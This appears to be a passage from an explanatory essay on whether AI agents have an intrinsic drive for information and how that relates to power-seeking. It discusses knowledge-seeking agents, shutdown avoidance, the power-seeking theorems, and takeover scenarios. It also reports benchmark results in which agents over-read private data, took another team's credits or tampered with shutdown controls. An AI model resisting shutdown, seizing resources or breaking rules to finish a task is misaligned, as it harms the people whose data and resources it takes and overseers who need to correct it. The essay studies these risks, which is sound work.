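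Models' descriptions of their own inner lives are no more reliable. During its run without a task, Gemini defined curiosity as an "internal drive to reduce uncertainty by seeking new information". Szeider also had different models continue the finished conversations and rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a person's). The ratings depended heavily on which model answered. When continuing GPT-5's conversations, GPT-5 gave itself 1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave itself 7.3 on average.

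Amayuelas and colleagues argue from the design of current agents that they are not curious, but a model's choices test more directly whether its curious manner reflects a preference. In Zhang's puzzles, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read a free record that was no use to them. By the estimate above, each left it unread about four times in five.

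## What a drive for information would mean for power and resources

Suppose a town asks an AI agent to find out why the fish in its lake are dying. The agent needs access to the water company's sensors. It may also need a boat, chemicals and electricity to run tests, and computing power to model how pollution spreads. If the answer depends on what happens when the ice melts, the agent has to still be running in spring. All of these are forms of power, because they would help with many goals besides this one. Information can also bring power, since an agent that learns a password can reach more sensors.

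An agent can want all this for purely practical reasons. A drive for information would increase what it was willing to give up to get it. As in the two-box game, if the agent values each bit at $v$ units and a source would provide $I$ bits, access is worth up to

$$\mathrm{VoI}+vI.$$

A drive too weak to notice in a small test could matter a great deal on a large scale. An agent that valued each bit at 0.001 units would give up at most that much to learn one bit by looking in a box after its choice was locked. But a company archive from which it could learn 10 million bits would be worth 10,000 units to it, even if nothing in the archive helped with its task. This assumes that each new bit is worth as much to the agent as the last. Human curiosity often doesn't work this way, since someone who enjoys a crossword may not want to do thousands of them.

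### When an agent has learned enough

An agent that seeks information only for a limited task has no reason to gather more once it knows enough to complete the task. For example, an agent asked to find out why fish are dying has no use for more sensors once it knows that a leaking pipe is killing them.

The wording of the task can remove this limit. Suppose there are two possible causes, equally likely, and each independent test identifies the right one 90% of the time. The agent can be 90% sure after one test, 98.8% sure after two that agree, and 99.9% sure after three that agree. If the town asks for 99% certainty, the agent can stop after three tests that agree, but if the town asks it to be as certain as possible and tests are free, it always has a reason to run another. It would then keep wanting boats and chemicals for more tests, even with no intrinsic interest in lakes.

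An agent that values information as an end could also run out of things to learn, but only in a small world. Ten locked boxes, each equally likely to be full or empty, can provide 10 bits and no more. In general, if an agent gives probability $P(\theta)$ to each possible account of a fixed world, the information it can expect to gain about which account is true never exceeds

$$H=-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta).$$

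When there are infinitely many possible accounts, $H$ can be infinite. The real world also keeps producing new facts, such as tomorrow's weather.

An agent that valued only information would keep seeking it even as returns diminished. If it learned 100 bits in its first year and then half as many each year as the year before, its total would never reach 200, but it would always have something left to learn. If it also valued other things, it would eventually do better to use its computing power for those. Since it doesn't, even a tiny gain in information would justify using all the computing power it had.

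### Agents that want only knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an ideal agent of this extreme kind, which has no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It starts with a probability for every world that a computer program could produce, and it tries to rule out as many of those worlds as it can. No real computer could run it in full, but it shows what a pure drive for information would lead to.

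Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define this agent's utility after a history $h$ of actions and observations as

$$u(h)=-\rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the total starting probability of all the worlds that still fit the history. If eight worlds are equally likely at first and the agent rules out six, its utility rises from −1 to −0.25. The agent counts only what it will know a fixed number of steps ahead, so it is willing to learn nothing for a while if that will help it know more later. For example, it might spend years building a telescope.

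Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others in a world that contains a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses.

| What the agent values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Reaching a goal | Shows itself evidence that it has reached the goal |
| Predicting its observations | Makes its observations easy to predict |
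| Knowledge of its world | Avoids constant use, because invented observations teach it nothing |

An agent that values reward will start using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability it needs is at most $1/(2-\bar r)$. With an average reward of 0.5, that is at most two thirds.

Ring and Orseau count it in the knowledge-seeking agent's favour that it alone behaves as its designers intended. However, people also could not satisfy this agent with fake information. An agent that feeds itself rewards needs only to keep doing so safely, and they argue that it can come to behave like an agent that seeks only to survive. A knowledge-seeking agent has to keep interacting with the real world, so it has a lasting use for sensors, materials and access.

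An agent driven to gather information also has a reason to avoid being destroyed or switched off, and that reason is stronger when it has more left to learn. Ring and Orseau write that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". Suppose an experiment would teach the agent 5 bits but has a 10% chance of destroying it. If it could otherwise expect to learn another 100 bits, the expected loss is 10 bits and it should refuse. If it has only 40 bits left to learn, the expected loss is 4 bits and it should go ahead.

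How an agent measures information affects what it would do with its resources. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) separates agents that seek unpredictable observations from agents that seek information gain. Noise distracts the first kind, as static distracts agents rewarded for prediction error, so a dice-rolling machine might keep such an agent occupied. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent of the second kind, which does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Permanent shutdown would presumably be such a trap, because the agent could learn nothing afterwards.

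These agents also never stop experimenting, whereas the cheesecake eater eventually stops and enjoys the best recipe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that they do not have to balance exploring against using what they know, so they can concentrate entirely on exploring. A trained agent with an information drive would probably have other goals too, and those would limit how much it would give up to learn more.

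### The theorems about power

Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to seek power whatever they value, because power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. In their model, an agent moves between states, each state has a reward, and the agent always acts in the best way for its goal. The power of a state $s$ is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals $R$:

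$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state, permanently in both cases, has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such random rewards averages 2/3.

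The main results come from rearranging rewards. Suppose an agent can end up in room A, in room B or switched off, and these endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 units of reward in some order. Being switched off is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for many environments. Whatever the starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. They conclude that agents that maximize their average reward will tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

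These theorems don't directly cover the search for information, because the agents in them can see the whole state of their world and already know how best to act. Turner and colleagues leave worlds with hidden facts to future work, but they mention that avoiding death in Atari video games helps an agent whether it wants to finish the game or satisfy its curiosity.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a more general approach that includes information. He counts one position as more powerful than another if an agent in it can bring about every set of probabilities over outcomes available in the other, and others too. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position widens the agent's options in every direction, an agent with any preferences will choose it, and will accept at least a small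 risk to get it.

Free information never narrows an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney therefore treats gathering information as one way of gaining power, and notes its close connection to Good's theorem. Survival also keeps options open, since a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Money, energy and computing power do the same to the extent that they help with every goal.

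Tarsney also proves that this reasoning often gives no answer. For example, if there are four possible outcomes, one position might let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second. Nobody can say which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

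He expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. If AI agents instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power will carry risks and close off options, and the theory will predict much less.

### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for power-seeking AI are overstated. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

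He makes a similar complaint about the theorems. An agent that is already trying to take control has reason to avoid shutdown, since people would want to stop it. But this doesn't show that the agent would try to take control in the first place.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. Designers could then make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if agents recognize that all its states are much the same, the number of states doesn't reliably predict what they will do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown loses its support.

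Last, he objects to counting rearrangements at all. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He would behave differently if his values were reversed, but that does not mean he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more arrangements of his values that favour crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Developers likewise train agents towards particular goals, so the share of all conceivable goals that favour power is weak evidence about the agents they will build.

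A drive for information would change this argument by replacing a guess about random goals with something known about the agent, which answers part of the objection to counting. It could also help in cases where Tarsney's theory makes no prediction, since we would expect the agent to lean towards the position from which it could learn more. Finally, the agent would lose interest in Dreamland, because it would soon know all about counting sheep and have nothing left to learn there, while it could still learn much from the world outside.

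The drive would matter most after the agent had achieved its other goals. An agent that wants information only to clean up a lake has no further use for its sensors once the lake is clean. An agent with an intrinsic drive for information would still want them, and would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to take them. Power would remain a means for this agent, whereas the agent in Turner's separate argument comes to value power for its own sake. The drive would give the agent no reason to keep resources that would not help it learn.

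Even if power helps an agent gather information, a drive for information would not by itself lead to catastrophe. Many people are curious about their neighbours but don't break into their houses to read their letters. Whether an agent would take control of people's resources depends on how much it values information compared with honesty, obedience and human welfare, and on how likely it is to succeed. Gathering information also need not leave less for others, since copying a public database leaves the original intact. But two laboratories can't burn the same fuel, so we should expect the worst conflicts over large experiments and computing power.

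### Whether a curious AI would keep people around

Some people hope that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer. When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

An agent that was unsure what it might want to know later would have a reason to keep people alive for now. People are complicated and hard to predict, and as far as anyone knows there is nothing like them elsewhere. Killing them would be irreversible, and the agent could no longer study them. Thorstad mentions a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

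Yudkowsky and Soares reply that keeping people alive is not the best way to satisfy an AI's curiosity. People use land, energy and materials that the AI could put into telescopes, particle accelerators or computers. If people's only protection were that the AI found them interesting, they would have to teach it more than it could learn by using the same resources in any other way. They would also have to keep doing so, even though the AI would presumably understand them better each year.

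An AI could also learn a great deal from far fewer people. A random sample of about 9,600 is enough to estimate any percentage to within one point, 95% of the time, however large the population. An AI with questions of that kind would have little need for the other eight billion people. It might also prefer to study recordings, simulations, or creatures it had designed to be more interesting.

An AI's interest in people also wouldn't guarantee that they lived well. Biologists find mice interesting and keep millions of them in cages. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test treatments on them. An AI that wanted only knowledge would have even less reason to object to this experiment than Russell's AI, which wants knowledge only as a means to a cure.

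Thorstad doubts that a modern AI would make this mistake. He put the example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused, saying that its goal was to reduce suffering. A statement in a chat is limited evidence of what an agent would do, but it points to a gap in Musk's argument. If an AI refused to experiment on people, its concern for them would protect them, and it could have that concern without being curious. Curiosity would help only if the AI still found people more interesting than anything else it could do with the resources they use.

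### Reading more than the task requires

Today's agents have access to a lot of private data, though they can't take over laboratories. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured over-collection, meaning reading or retrieving more data than a task requires. They wrote 1,182 routine tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and decided in advance what information each task needed. Every task could be finished without reading anything else.

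In one task, an agent needed two blood test results from a patient's record. It could request only those two fields, or request every field and also receive the patient's national identity number and home address. In another, a user asked for a scholarship report in a Word document. A spreadsheet with the same name contained details of a student's psychiatric treatment, so an agent that opened it collected more information than the task required.

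All ten models over-collected, in between 7% and 52% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also gave five of them an instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Tasks completed | Over-collected | Over-collected with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 36% |

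There are simpler explanations for this behavior than a drive for information, although such a drive would also produce it. Asking for every field is often the easiest way to get the right ones. If a narrow request misses something important 20% of the time and the agent has to ask once more, it will make 1.2 requests on average, while an agent that asks for everything makes one. The agents in *PrivacyPeek* had at most six steps for each task and lost nothing by reading extra fields, so an agent whose only goal was to finish the task could reasonably have asked for everything.

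Thoroughness could have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues counted information as unnecessary if it was useful only for confirmation or context. A careful assistant might open the spreadsheet to check that it agreed with the Word document, and developers may well have rewarded such care in training. Models that completed more tasks tended to over-collect more, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the ten models. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4, the most successful model, and over-collected in 21% of them, compared with 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, so a model can do good work without reading so much.

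One result looks more like human curiosity about forbidden things. In some tasks, the private data carried a confidentiality warning. When Zhang and colleagues questioned the agents afterwards, five agents revealed private information at least 3 percentage points more often in these tasks than in the others. However, this result compares different tasks, and it measures what agents revealed, not what they chose to read. A warning can also draw attention to a passage simply because it stands out.

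The way companies set up agents makes over-collection more likely. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, point out that agents may get access to more data than they need so that they can search it for the relevant parts. For this study, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents on 12 everyday tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, and left irrelevant files and records in place, as a real office would. No agent did every task both correctly and safely, and agents often succeeded at a task while reading information they did not need.

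Neither study measured what agents would give up to get the extra data. Penalizing agents for each unnecessary field they collect, or offering them useless fields after they finish the task, would help to show whether they have a drive for information or are collecting it out of convenience or care.

### Breaking rules to finish the job

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven office-like tasks in which agents could gain resources or stay running by breaking rules. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could take credits from another team without the required approval. In others, it could use someone else's account to get more computing power or tamper with the controls that were about to shut it down.

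Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 attempts to 37 in 210. When the budget was 500 credits short and the official procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

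Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also compared two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Agents took it in about 8% of attempts when it would help with the task, but in only about 0.5% when it was useless. This resembles the two-box game before and after the choice is locked, and these agents behaved as if they wanted resources only because they were useful. The researchers also reviewed the agents' records and confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first.

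The benchmark covered credits, accounts and continued operation, so it offers little direct evidence about a desire for information. The closest task let a customer support agent keep hidden notes for its future sessions. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they recorded what agents did, not why.

Even a serious break-in could result from a model trying to finish its task. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a simulated system, but a setup mistake has connected it to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's computers instead. A break-in is an obvious way to get information, but the task called for one, so this would be poor evidence that the model had an intrinsic drive to gather information. It might just have pursued its task recklessly and ignored signs that the system was real.

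Developers can restrict what agents can access without settling what motivates them. Zhang and colleagues recommend tools that return only selected fields, and checks that run before an agent opens a file. An agent motivated only to finish its task has a reason to get around these restrictions when they block the task, while an agent with a drive for information would still have a reason after the task was done.
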